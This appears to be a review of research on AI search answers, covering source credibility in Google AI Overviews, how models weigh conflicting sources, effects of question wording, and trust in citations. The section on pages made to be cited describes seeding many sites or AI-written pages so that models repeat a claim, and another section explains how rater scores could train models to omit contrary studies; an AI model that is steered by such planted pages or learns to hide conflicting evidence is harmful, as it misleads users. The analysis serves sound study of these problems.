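The two audits seem to disagree about the quality of the sources, and an earlier study makes the question harder to settle. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran thousands of searches with settings for 243 countries in 2024 and 2025. They used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which assesses news sites and other media.

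| Study | Searches | Measure of quality | Compared with | Sources cited in AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches, spring 2026 | Credibility score for the website, from 0 to 1 | All links on the first page | More credible (0.732 against 0.611) |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions, September 2026 | Six criteria applied to each page | Top five results | Lower on four criteria, no difference on two |
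| Aral and colleagues | Mostly older collections of real queries | High or low credibility rating for the website | First page of results | Fewer high-credibility and more low-credibility sources |

Much of the disagreement between the two audits comes from what they compared Overviews with. The first pages that Xu and colleagues saved had about 32 links each, and half of those links led to platforms such as Facebook and YouTube, where almost anyone can post. Only 14.2% of the links in Overviews did. That was an easy standard for Overviews to beat, and many readers never scroll far enough to see all the links on a first page.

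The advantage disappeared when the researchers looked only at the top of the page. The first link had an average score of 0.777, compared with 0.740 for the Overviews' sources on the same searches. For the first five links, the scores were almost equal, at 0.740 and 0.734. The health audit also used the top five, and its differences were small too. The largest was a Cohen's d of 0.19, for whether a page had a credentialed author or reviewer or came from a recognised institution.

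The difference in topic explains less. The other audit included some health searches, although Agnoli and colleagues describe its searches as non-medical. The cited websites scored higher than the full first page in that category too (0.737 against 0.645).

The measures also capture different kinds of quality. The trending audit's score combines several expert and public ratings of a whole website (Reuters scores 1, *The New York Times* 0.859 and Facebook 0.407), so it can't show whether one article is more careful than another on the same site. In the health audit, software used two checklists to look for signs such as a credentialed author, a visible date, references and a disclosure statement on each page. A page can pass all of these checks and still give bad advice. Scores on the two checklists correlated only weakly with how well an Overview met the doctors' criteria (−0.05 and 0.10).

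Four well-known health institutions (the Cleveland Clinic, the Mayo Clinic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Britain's National Health Service) supplied 20% of the top five results but 13% of the Overviews' citations. Three commercial publishers, WebMD, Healthline and Ubie, supplied 3.5% of the results and 5.1% of the citations. Part of this shift may occur because Overviews cite more pages and each institution has a limited number on any one subject. The US National Institutes of Health was the most common source in both groups, at about 12%.

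The findings of Aral and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the trending audit. Xu and colleagues suggest that broad rating categories hide differences between sites. But when they applied another rating from Media Bias/Fact Check to their own data, the Overviews' sources still scored higher than those on the full first page, so the type of rating can't fully explain the discrepancy.

Coverage may matter more, because only about a fifth of the domains in the study by Aral and colleagues had a credibility rating. The researchers also merged "medium" credibility with "low", so a site with an uneven record counted the same as one that promotes conspiracy theories. Nearly nine in ten of their queries came from three research collections built from questions to Google, Bing and the forum Quora. Google has also changed its Overviews since 2025. Their result could be right for those queries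 and that period but not apply to trending searches in 2026. The same limits apply to their finding that Overviews cite fewer left-leaning sources and more centrist and right-leaning ones than ordinary search does.

Researchers also disagree about how varied the sources are. Aral and colleagues found that Overviews linked more often to the 1,000 most visited websites. In the trending audit, by contrast, the 100 most common sites supplied 57.1% of the Overviews' citations and 72.3% of first-page links, so the Overviews drew on a wider range of sites. The many social media links on those first pages probably explain part of the difference. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026), which examined Chinese and English searches, concludes that an overview can display several references without drawing on a broad range of sources.

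Comparisons of chatbots also depend on the measure used. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) found that most of the sources cited were highly credible and that Perplexity had the largest share of such sources. *SourceBench* (2026), which also scores sources on qualities such as relevance and objectivity, placed Perplexity's Sonar Pro among its three lowest-scoring systems.

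### Relevance and reliability

When a system fetches pages that disagree, the model has to select which to follow. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) studied this in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* using the ConflictingQA dataset. It pairs contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, with real web passages that support each answer.

The researchers gave a model one passage supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", told it to use only that text, and recorded its answer. They then paired each passage with other opposing passages, showing each pair in both orders. A passage's win rate is the share of its trials in which the model gave the answer the passage supported. For example, if a passage is paired with five opposing passages in both orders and the model sides with it in seven of the ten trials, its win rate is 70%.

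In four of the five models (all but GPT-4), passages closer in meaning to the question had clearly higher win rates. How easy a passage was to read made no difference.

The researchers then edited the passages to test cause and effect. Small changes that made a passage look more relevant to the question raised its win rate, even though its evidence stayed much the same. Adding scientific references or rewriting the passage in a more neutral tone either had no effect or lowered the win rate. Wan and colleagues conclude that models rely too much on relevance and largely ignore features that people use to judge credibility.

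That conclusion applies only to the text of a page, because the models were not given web addresses or publication dates and so could not favor a cancer institute over a sweetener company. The extra references were a poor sign of better evidence because a language model had inserted them, so ignoring them was not necessarily a mistake. The models are now obsolete, but later experiments have filled the main gap by including the source of each claim.

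### Do newer models weigh sources better?

Models can distinguish an official source from an anonymous one. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models pairs of tables about an invented subject, such as a person or organisation. The two tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. The researchers measured how attributing the tables to different invented sources changed the probability of each answer.

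The models generally favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. But they could switch to a less credible source's information when it appeared more than once. Repetition is a poor guide to accuracy on the web, where dozens of sites may copy one mistaken report.

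Models do much worse at telling reliable news sites from unreliable ones. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. After a model answered, they told it that a named news site gave a certain figure, and asked for its answer again. The figure was either correct or a third, half, double or triple the true number. The 132 sites ranged from reliable to unreliable and from obscure to popular.

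A model that distinguished well between sources would move its answer further towards a figure from a more reliable site. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared cases in which two sites gave the same figure in answer to the same question. The models' answers moved further for the more reliable site only 51% to 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The size of the change had a correlation of 0.03 with a site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. The researchers point out that popularity counted about twice as much, but both effects are tiny, and in practice the models treated all the sites much alike.

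Newer and larger models were no better at this, although they were better at resisting false figures. GPT-5 kept a correct answer 92% of the time when given a wrong one, compared with 58% for the older GPT-3.5. A model can use its own knowledge to reject an implausible number, but it needs to know news sites' track records to prefer one to another.

The models could rate the sites' reliability with some accuracy. When the researchers asked them to do so before answering again, the ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the credibility score used in the trending audit. But the models' answers were only partly consistent with these ratings. The correlation between a site's rating and the size of the change was 0.46, far below the 1 that full consistency would give. The correlation with the site's actual reliability was only 0.089, so asking the model to consider the source helps only a little.

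These experiments test only one step. In a finished product, a search engine may remove the worst pages before the model receives any, so the product could do better than its model alone. Ashkinaze and colleagues also reported each claim to the model in a single sentence instead of supplying a page, though two smaller models behaved similarly when the claim looked like a search result. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and its successors may judge sources better.

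The trade-off between relevance and authority also appears in systems that search the web. In *SourceBench*, GPT-5 had the best sources overall. Pages found by Gensee, a search tool, scored higher than GPT-5's on relevance but lower on the authority of their authors and publishers.

### When raters reward convincing references

A model may also learn from the people who rate its answers to choose one-sided sources. The WebGPT developers warned that their training rewarded convincing references over fair ones.

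Suppose a user asks whether standing desks relieve back pain, and a search finds five studies. Two small ones report relief. The other three, including the largest, find no clear difference. The model writes two drafts. In the first, it cites only the two favourable studies and says standing desks help. In the second, it cites all five and says any benefit is doubtful. Three raters score each draft out of 10 for how convincingly its references support it.

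| Draft | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites the two favourable studies | 9 | 8 | 9 | 8.7 |
| Cites all five studies | 7 | 8 | 6 | 7.0 |

The raters have done what they were asked to do. Both references in the one-sided draft plainly support its conclusion. The fair draft cites studies that disagree, and its conclusion depends on a judgement about which are stronger. The raters cannot tell from the one-sided draft that three studies are missing. A model trained on these scores would learn to leave out studies that conflict with its conclusion.

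Choosing among many drafts, as WebGPT did with its batches of 64, can make the problem worse. If only one draft in ten is one-sided, the chance that a batch of 64 contains at least one is

1 − 0.9⁶⁴ ≈ 0.999

If the one-sided drafts always receive the highest predicted ratings, users will see one almost every time, even though the model seldom writes them.

Raters could also score drafts for fair coverage. If they gave the one-sided draft 2 out of 10 for coverage and the fair draft 9, the totals would be 10.7 and 16.0, and training would favour the fair draft. But raters can't give those scores unless they know what the one-sided draft left out. To find out, they would have to search for the other studies themselves, which is work the references were supposed to save them.

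There is little direct evidence that training has had this effect. WebGPT's developers saw a possible early sign of it when the system tended to accept the assumptions built into a question, but that tendency could equally have come from the underlying language model or the search results. They also asked raters to judge how trustworthy the references were, which should have discouraged the worst choices of source. The experiments with conflicting sources show that models can choose evidence on poor grounds, but they don't show that training on raters' judgments caused this. A better test would train copies of one model on different rating schemes and compare which findings each copy leaves out.

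### Pages made to be cited

People who publish web pages have their own reasons to influence which sources are chosen. Marketers have long designed pages to rank highly in search results, and a mention in an AI answer is now another way to reach customers. Wan and colleagues acknowledged that companies could use findings like theirs to get their products mentioned more often, and noted that other researchers were already studying how to make a page more prominent in AI answers.

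Propagandists can exploit the same weaknesses. Schuster and colleagues regard the effect of repetition as a serious vulnerability to disinformation. A government or political group that controls many websites can publish the same claim on all of them, and a model may treat the copies as independent confirmation. On an obscure subject, one page may be enough. The hot dog hoax worked with a single blog post, probably because no other page covered the invented championship.

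AI makes it easy to produce such pages in large numbers, and they may have an advantage once a system retrieves them. Schuster and colleagues cite earlier research in which models given conflicting passages tended to favor text written by a language model. An error in one AI-written page could therefore spread to the answers that cite it, and then to new pages based on those answers.

Neither audit of AI Overviews counted how many cited pages came from an AI system, a marketing campaign or a state-linked site. The closest figures cover broader groups. In the trending audit, 14.2% of links led to social platforms, but these include links to company accounts and ordinary users as well as to anyone trying to plant a claim. At least half of the cited pages carried advertising, which gives their owners a reason to seek visitors, but many reputable newspapers carry it too.

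Sites rated as questionable, conspiratorial or satirical made up less than 0.5% of Aral and colleagues' data, which suggests that Overviews seldom cite sites well known for false information. But most domains had no rating, and a new website promoting a product or a government would probably have none either. Ratings of whole websites would also miss an AI-written or sponsored article on a respected site.

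## Does the wording of a question shape the answer?

The person asking also influences which pages a system selects, usually without meaning to. Searching for the benefits of caffeine brings up different pages than searching for its risks, and people tend to choose words that fit what they already believe.

### Two questions about bottled water

Suppose two neighbours disagree about whether their town should ban bottled water. One asks an AI system "Why should we ban bottled water?" and the other asks "Why should we not ban bottled water?" Each question already assumes a position. The system looks for pages that match the words, so it might find pages about plastic waste for one neighbour and pages about unsafe tap water and lost jobs for the other. It then gives reasons for the assumed position, with citations, but doesn't assess whether a ban is a good idea. Both neighbours can open the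 cited pages, find that they support the answer, and feel surer of what they thought before.

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put these two questions to GPT-5 Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web at length and writes a report. Each report mostly argued for the side taken in its question. The report against a ban mentioned plastic waste only to play it down, and cited research that bottled water has the smallest environmental footprint of all packaged drinks. That comparison leaves out tap water, which supporters of a ban generally want people to drink.

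### Do people search for what they already believe?

*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In one, 768 people said what they believed about six topics and what they would type into Google to learn more. An assistant who did not know the hypotheses rated the direction of each search. Between 9% and 34% of the searches leaned to one side, depending on the topic. The direction of a search correlated only weakly with the person's prior belief (0.13 to 0.24). The correlation was higher, at 0.34, when 713 other people picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about.

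The researchers then tested whether a slanted search changes what people believe. They randomly assigned 1,658 people to one of two opposite Google searches, such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad". Another 774 people read ChatGPT's response to one of these queries. The table gives the difference in belief (Cohen's d) between people given opposite queries.

| Topic | People's own searches that leaned to one side | Effect of opposite queries on Google | Effect of opposite queries on ChatGPT |
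|---|---|---|---|
| Health effects of caffeine | 25% | 1.08 | Unclear |
| Nuclear energy | 17% | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| Future gas prices | 16% | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Future crime rates | 9% | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Bitcoin's effect on society | 13% | 0.69 | Not tested |
| Economic effect of coronavirus | 34% | 0.50 | Not tested |

Beliefs always differed in the direction of the query. The paper gives a difference of 0.1 for caffeine on ChatGPT, but this is probably a misprint, because a difference that small would not have been significant with about 200 people.

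People might have given the answer that their assigned query seemed to call for. To check, the researchers showed 251 people the same page of results but varied which caffeine search they said had produced it. Beliefs did not differ between the groups, so the results themselves must have caused most of the effect.

The ChatGPT model was GPT-3.5, which is now old. Its responses acknowledged the other side. For example, after listing caffeine's benefits, it added that too much can cause insomnia. Urminsky concludes in Chicago Booth Review's *Should AI Disagree with You?* (2026) that a small caveat at the end doesn't offset several one-sided paragraphs.

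These effects are large partly because everyone received a slanted query. Another study followed people from their initial beliefs, through their searches, to their later beliefs. In that study, 751 people wrote their own searches about caffeine, but only half of them used what they had written. The rest searched for "caffeine health benefits and risks".

Each extra point of prior belief went with 0.64 extra points of belief afterwards among people who used their own search, compared with 0.55 among people who used the balanced search. The difference was significant, but most of the initial disagreement remained after a balanced search. The researchers estimated that the direction of the search terms accounted for 0.045 of the 0.64, or about 7%. Wording therefore does little to preserve the existing beliefs of the average person looking up caffeine, though it matters more for the minority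 whose searches clearly lean one way.

A slanted search can also affect what people do. In the Netherlands, 346 students searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, then chose an energy drink to take home. Among those who had looked up benefits, 52% chose the caffeinated version, compared with 36% of those who had looked up risks.

### Showing people broader results

Leung and Urminsky first tried to get people to correct for the slant themselves. Asking them to search again did not weaken the link between earlier and later beliefs, though only 130 people took part. But asking people beforehand to imagine the results of the opposite search cut the gap between the benefits and risks groups from 1.67 points to 0.87 on a 7-point scale.

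The researchers also changed the search results without telling the participants. In one study, 770 people used a custom search engine to find out how thinking abilities change with age. Half saw Google's results for their own search, and half saw a mixture of results that were positive and negative about ageing. Those who saw the mixture had more positive beliefs afterwards, averaging 3.88 compared with 3.28 for the other group.

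In a similar test, 793 people each wrote their own question for a chatbot built on ChatGPT. For half, the chatbot had hidden instructions to give the most relevant and accurate answer. For the other half, it had hidden instructions to give a balanced view with pros and cons. Both versions limited answers to about 250 words. Average beliefs were again more positive with the broader answers (3.98 against 3.40, Cohen's d about 0.39). People rated the two kinds of answer as similarly useful and relevant.

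The test shows that a hidden instruction can change opinions when people choose their own questions. The researchers did not compare people's beliefs with the evidence on ageing, so the test doesn't show whether the broader answers left them better informed. If that evidence mostly points one way, an instruction to give pros and cons could produce false balance. Leung and Urminsky warn that broader results could expose some people to more misinformation, and that people with strong political views may not change their minds.

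Microsoft's AI-assisted Bing broadened some questions on its own before searching. For example, it rewrote "nuclear energy is good" as "nuclear energy pros and cons". Urminsky says the effect of wording disappeared on topics where Bing did this. But Bing was inconsistent, and the effect persisted for caffeine. Google's query fan-out, which runs extra searches, could reduce the effect if those searches covered the other side, or strengthen it if they all kept the user's slant.

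### How often do answers take one side?

Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Search Engines in the AI Era*, watched people use answer engines, the paper's term for AI search tools that cite sources. They presented it at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. The 21 participants were mostly doctoral students and researchers. In a 90-minute video call, each used Google and one answer engine (Perplexity, Bing Copilot or YouChat).

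For part of the session, the researchers asked participants for their views on issues from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of public debates, then gave them questions that either matched or opposed those views, such as "Why should zoos exist?" or "Why should zoos not exist?" Nineteen of the 21 participants complained that the answers lacked other viewpoints, and 19 complained that the systems picked out material for one side, sometimes from pages that covered both.

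These figures count people who complained, so they don't show how often answers took one side. The study's click data may be more informative. Participants opened an average of 1.72 cited sources when the question went against their view, but only 0.48 when it matched. People seem less likely to check citations when an answer agrees with them, which is also when they are least likely to notice a slanted question. However, the sample was small, and the products date from October 2024.

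*DeepTRACE*, a follow-up by much the same team, does count one-sided answers. In August 2025, the researchers put 168 leading questions on ProCon topics to several systems. They called an answer one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for and one against the position in the question. GPT-5 with web search gave one-sided answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 54.7% for GPT-5 Deep Research, 80.1% for Gemini's deep research tool and 94.8% for Copilot's "Think Deeper" mode.

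The definition can overstate or understate one-sidedness. An answer made up entirely of neutral statements counts as one-sided, which may have inflated Copilot's figure, since only 13.2% of its statements were relevant to the question. But a single caveat makes an answer count as two-sided, even though caveats did little to balance ChatGPT's responses in the experiment on search terms. An AI model also did the sorting. Without neutral versions of the same questions, the percentages can't show how much of the one-sidedness came from the wording.

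### The same sources with different wording

The wording of a question could change which pages the system finds or what the model does with them. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested the second possibility by keeping the sources fixed. The researchers gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of clinical trials and pairs of questions such as "Is X safe for Y?" and "Is X dangerous for Y?", where X was a treatment and Y a condition. Another model judged whether the two answers reached the same conclusion about the evidence.

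Answers to opposite questions agreed 72.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% when the researchers asked the same positive question twice. The wording therefore made a real but small difference, and most of the disagreement would have occurred anyway because models' answers vary from one attempt to the next. Answers to opposite questions cited almost the same set of trials as answers to identical ones, so a reader could not have detected the change from the citations. The effect grew over conversations in which the user kept pressing one view.

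A false assumption in a question can make the answer less accurate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence in the Health Domain* (2025) reports that models answered health questions correctly most often when the question assumed something true, less often when it was neutral, and least often when it assumed something false. WebGPT's developers had seen a hint of the same problem in 2021. If people's questions reflect what they already believe, those who are mistaken would get less accurate answers than if they had asked neutrally, while those who are right would get more accurate ones.

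But when Hu and colleagues audited AI Overviews, they found no evidence that the answers followed the slant of the question. They compared positive, negative and neutral versions of questions about pregnancy and baby care, for example asking whether something was safe or unsafe, and controlled for topic and type of question. They point out that earlier studies that did find an effect had not controlled for both.

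The kind of question may explain much of this conflict. A model can answer "Is it unsafe to eat feta while pregnant?" with yes or no, whereas a direct answer to "Why should we ban bottled water?" gives only reasons for a ban. Google may also have taken more care with pregnancy than with other subjects.

### Selective exposure in chatbots

People may put more of their opinions into questions when they talk to a chatbot than when they type into a search box. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) tested this in *Generative Echo Chamber?* with 115 Americans and GPT-4. Participants researched universal health care, student debt or funding for sanctuary cities, using a conventional search engine, a chatbot, or a chatbot with links to its sources. All three drew on the same balanced set of documents.

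For each person, the researchers subtracted the percentage of queries that went against that person's view from the percentage that fitted it. The average difference was 1.5 percentage points with the search engine, 15.0 with the chatbot and 16.2 with the chatbot that gave links. Citations evidently did not make people's queries more balanced.

The effect on opinions was less clear. Chatbot users favoured a new article on their own side over an opposing one more strongly than search engine users did. But their stated attitudes did not change significantly, and neither group's essays were more one-sided. Each person wrote only three or four queries, so a single query could change a person's score a great deal.

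In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues gave some people a chatbot that shared their view and others one that opposed it. The score was 42.9 points with the agreeing chatbot and 15.6 with a neutral one. The opposing chatbot made little difference, at 12.3. An answer that agrees with people can therefore encourage more slanted questions, but an opposing answer does not seem to make their questions more balanced. However, the neutral group came from the first experiment, so people were not randomly assigned to it.

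### Flattery and requests for one side

The effect of wording is different from sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user. To flatter someone's opinions, a model needs some information about them, perhaps from earlier in the conversation. Wording can affect the answer even if the system has no information about the person, so turning off personalisation would not remove this effect. Someone who opposes a ban on bottled water but wants to understand its supporters could ask why we should ban bottled water, and would get the case for a ban. Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned the queries in their experiments, so the results could not have been tailored to participants' beliefs.

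*DeepTRACE* describes the two bottled water reports as sycophantic, but GPT-5 may just have answered the questions as they were worded. A student preparing for a debate needs arguments for one side, and someone who already knows the benefits of a drug may want to read only about its risks. A one-sided answer suits them better than a balanced one, which would include material they did not ask for.

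Urminsky agrees that it is not a problem if beliefs don't change when people are looking for material to support their views. In the studies that asked about motives, only 5% to 11% of participants said they had searched to confirm what they believed. That suggests most wanted to learn something, although people may be reluctant to admit they were seeking confirmation, and the topics were not heated political ones. One way to serve both groups is to let users choose how broadly to search. In a separate study of 101 people, 84% said they would be interested in a "Search Broadly" button.

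## Do citations make people trust answers too much?

Citations may reassure a person whose question has produced a one-sided answer. WebGPT's developers feared that citations would make people rely on its answers too much. Later experiments suggest that citations raise trust, but only slightly. Whether people then trust the answers too much depends on how accurate the answers are.

### High trust and over-trust

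Over-trust means relying on an answer more than its accuracy warrants. Even moderate trust may be over-trust if the system is unreliable, while strong trust in a very reliable system is not. Trust is well calibrated when it rises and falls with accuracy.

Suppose three people read the same 100 answers, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong.

| Reader | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Total mistakes |
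|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Accepts 70 answers at random | 63 | 7 | 27 | 34 |
| Spots most of the errors and accepts 88 answers | 86 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The third reader accepts more answers than the second but believes fewer wrong ones. The second reader is the most sceptical but makes the most mistakes, because they are just as likely to doubt a right answer as a wrong one.

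If citations persuaded the second reader to accept 80 randomly chosen answers instead of 70, that reader would believe one more wrong answer and nine more right ones. So a rise in trust can be good or bad. To find out whether citations cause over-trust, researchers would have to show people right and wrong answers, with and without citations, and see whether citations make people worse at telling which answers are right. Neither of the two main experiments on citations did this, although one accidentally included some wrong answers.

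### References, AI labels and warnings

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) describe a preregistered experiment with 4,927 American adults in March and April 2024. Participants read answers to nine queries, including "Will increased gun control lead to more or less crime?" and "How often do adults need vaccines". The text came from Google's AI search feature, then an opt-in test. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and the researchers combined these ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7. Participants also rated how willing they would be to share the answer with a friend.

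One group saw the text without links and knew that AI had written it. The table compares other groups with this one.

| What participants saw | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| The same text as a featured snippet, described as not written by AI | +0.043 | +0.141 |
| The AI answer with references | +0.091 | +0.121 |
| The AI answer with coloured marks showing certainty | −0.157 | −0.179 |

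The paper concludes that people trust identical text less when they believe AI wrote it, but the difference could easily be chance. The main analysis treats all 44,343 ratings as independent, although each person gave nine, and this makes small differences look more certain than they are. Li and Aral also ran a stricter test, repeatedly reshuffling people among the groups to see how often chance alone would produce a difference as large. By that test, the AI label significantly affected willingness to share but not trust (p = 0.27).

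The effect of references passed the stricter test, but it is small. The rise of 0.091 is the same as if one answer in eleven had gained one point on the 7-point scale.

A broken or irrelevant link made no detectable difference to trust. For seven of the nine answers, the researchers prepared a second version with one bad link, which was broken in five cases and led to an irrelevant page in two. Trust in these versions was 0.021 points lower, which was not statistically significant. Li and Aral conclude that references raise trust even when they are invalid or invented. But any other links in these answers still worked, so a reader could have opened one and found nothing wrong. The experiment doesn't show how people would react to an answer in which every link was bad.

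The researchers left the other two answers out of this comparison because Google's original text was already wrong. The answer about fighting inflation recommended higher government spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and it cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". References significantly raised trust in this answer, as they did for only two of the other eight, even though the cited article's title showed the mistake. This is the closest the experiment comes to showing over-trust, but it is only one answer. References did not significantly raise trust in the answer about vaccines, which also misreported its source.

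A green mark meant that Google had found content similar to the marked statement, and an orange mark meant that it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Trust was 0.338 points lower for answers with only orange marks than for answers with both colours.

The paper says that such marks reduce trust whether the system's confidence is high or low. That claim is too broad, because nobody saw an answer with only green marks. If the answers were split evenly between the two versions, the figures imply that orange marks alone lowered trust by about a third of a point and that the mixture barely changed it. A drop in trust is a problem only when the answer deserved more trust, and lower trust was a sensible response to the orange marks, because the researchers had placed them on claims after finding conflicting evidence online.

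### Random citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 participants each ask a ChatGPT-based chatbot ten questions of their own choice and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw zero, one or five citations, depending on their group. Each citation appeared as a number, and participants could hover over it to see the web address.

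After ChatGPT had answered, the software searched Google for pages that matched the text and added them as citations. Even the relevant citations were not faithful, because the model had never used the pages. For some participants, the software replaced the citations with random web addresses from searches on other people's questions.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant, so having a citation seems to matter more than how many there are.

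Ding and colleagues say in their summary that trust also rose when the citations were random, but their evidence for this is weak. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, they estimated that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no citations, and that random ones raised it by 0.27 points less, or only about 0.13 points. With groups of this size, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

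It is also unclear why relevance made a difference. Participants could tell a random citation from a relevant one only by hovering over it, which they did for 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%). For so few checks to lower the average by 0.27 points, each would have had to reduce trust by almost three points. Yet the answers with random citations that people checked averaged 7.55, only slightly below the average for answers with no citations. Some of the gap between relevant and random citations probably came from differences between the people in the two groups. This analysis also treated each person's ten ratings as independent.

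Neither experiment shows a large effect of citations on trust. Both used short answers, and participants had no reason to act on them. A reader deciding whether to take a medicine might care much more about where the advice came from.

### Does checking reduce trust?

People who checked a citation in the experiment by Ding and colleagues tended to trust the answer less. Checking may have lowered their trust, but they may equally have checked because they already doubted the answer. The paper's summary describes a decrease in trust "when participants checked the citations", which suggests that checking was the cause.

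The researchers' own theory favours the second explanation. They draw on the philosopher Annette Baier, who treated trust as a willingness not to monitor someone. A customer who trusts a mechanic doesn't watch the repair, but one who has doubts might. Similarly, a reader who trusts an answer has no need to look at its sources.

Their data fit this theory better than the idea that checking causes distrust. If people had lost trust because they found irrelevant addresses, they should have been warier of the chatbot's next few answers. But when the researchers compared ratings before and after each check, they found no drop. Li and Aral looked for a similar effect among people whose first answer contained a bad link. Participants spent the longest on that first page, but a bad link there did not significantly reduce their trust in the first answer or in the whole set.

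A third factor could also produce the pattern. People might rate an answer lower because its subject is difficult, and be curious about its source for the same reason, without either reaction causing the other.

The measure of checking is also crude. Moving the mouse over a number reveals only an address, not whether the page supports the answer. Some movements may have been accidental. Among people with five citations, 59 of 101 checked at least once, compared with 24 of 96 people with one, but five numbers are easier to brush by accident. A better experiment would ask a random half of participants to open and read a source before rating the answer. If only some of the sources supported the text, it would also show whether reading them improves people's judgement or just makes them more suspicious.

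### Trust in answers that contain errors

In *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026) tested whether people trust AI text more when it is accurate, although the text they used had no citations. They showed participants a hospital's discharge instructions next to a version by GPT-4o, first in an experiment with 338 students and then in one with 563 online workers. Some participants saw an accurate GPT-4o version. Others saw one in which the researchers had changed important medical details, in three places in the first experiment and six in the second. Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 5.

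People trusted the accurate versions more in both experiments, but in the second the difference was only about 0.2 points for people with average dependency on AI. Six errors in a medical text had little effect on trust, even though the correct instructions were on the same screen. This suggests that trust followed accuracy only weakly. The online workers received 50 cents each, so some may not have compared the texts carefully, and the researchers did not ask whether people had noticed the errors.

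Ahmed and colleagues mainly studied learned dependency, which means habitual reliance on AI at the expense of independent thinking. They measured it by asking people how much they agreed with statements about their use of AI. People with higher scores trusted the AI text more overall, and their trust depended less on whether the text was accurate.

In the second experiment, each extra point on the 5-point dependency scale reduced the effect of accuracy on trust by 0.46 points. The model predicts that a person one point below the average would trust the accurate text 0.66 points more than the altered one, while a person one point above would trust the altered text 0.26 points more. Heavy users of AI are unlikely to prefer medical instructions with mistakes in them, so the model probably exaggerates the pattern for people far from the average.

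Some people's tendency to agree with any survey statement could also have contributed. They would score highly on both dependency and trust, regardless of the text they had read. Two of the four trust statements in the second experiment were about AI tools in general ("I trust AI tools"), which makes this more likely. In the first experiment, the trust and dependency scales overlapped so much that the researchers could not show that they measured different things.

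The results don't show that using AI heavily makes people worse at spotting errors, because the researchers randomly assigned accuracy but could not assign how much people depended on AI. Careless readers may be more inclined to depend on AI in the first place.

### Do readers open the sources?

Browsing records are better evidence than surveys of whether people check sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* reports on the March 2025 browsing of 900 American adults who had agreed to install a tracking app. They made 68,879 different Google searches, 18% of which produced an AI summary.

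People clicked a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They were also more likely to end their browsing session after visiting a page with a summary (26%) than after visiting one without (16%).

The 1% figure may be somewhat too low. Pew Research Center did not record the pages people saw, so it reran the same searches in April and compared those results with the addresses people had visited next. The links could have changed in the meantime, and Pew counted only the first three sources in each summary. However, it also credited the summary with any click on a link that appeared both there and among the ordinary results, which could have raised the figure.

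The comparison between pages with and without summaries has a different weakness, because Google adds summaries mostly to longer searches and questions, and people might click less after those searches anyway. Google dismissed the study as relying on "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land.

Agarwal and Sen's field experiment avoids this weakness because people were randomly assigned to see AI Overviews or not. Of the 1,065 participants, 374 had the Overviews hidden by a browser extension, 396 still saw them, and 295 went to AI Mode for every search. The first draft of the paper, *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026), gives these results for searches on which Google produced an Overview.

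| | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid clicks to other websites, per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |

Overviews reduced clicks by 38%, close to the 39.8% reported in a later draft. On searches where Google had no Overview to show, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if Overviews caused the drop.

Even when the extension hid the Overview, more than half of the searches were zero-click searches, in which the user opens none of the results. Many people had evidently found what they needed in the headlines and extracts, given up, or searched again. Overviews add to an existing habit of not opening pages.

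People in this experiment opened a result in 28% of searches with an Overview, whereas the people Pew tracked did so in about 9% of visits. Much of the gap may be because Agarwal and Sen recorded clicks directly and recruited only active users of Chrome on desktop computers.

Links inside the Overviews still received few of the clicks, about 8% of the total according to Agarwal and Sen. If that share applies to searches with an Overview, people opened a cited source about three times per hundred such searches. This may overstate how often they were checking the answer, because someone might open a source to buy a product or read more about something they already believed.

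A small share of readers can still matter to an individual website. Southern (2026) reports in *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* that one site withdrew from Google's AI features and estimated from the change that they had supplied 21% of its clicks. Because that figure is a share of the site's clicks, it does not show how many readers of AI answers opened a source.

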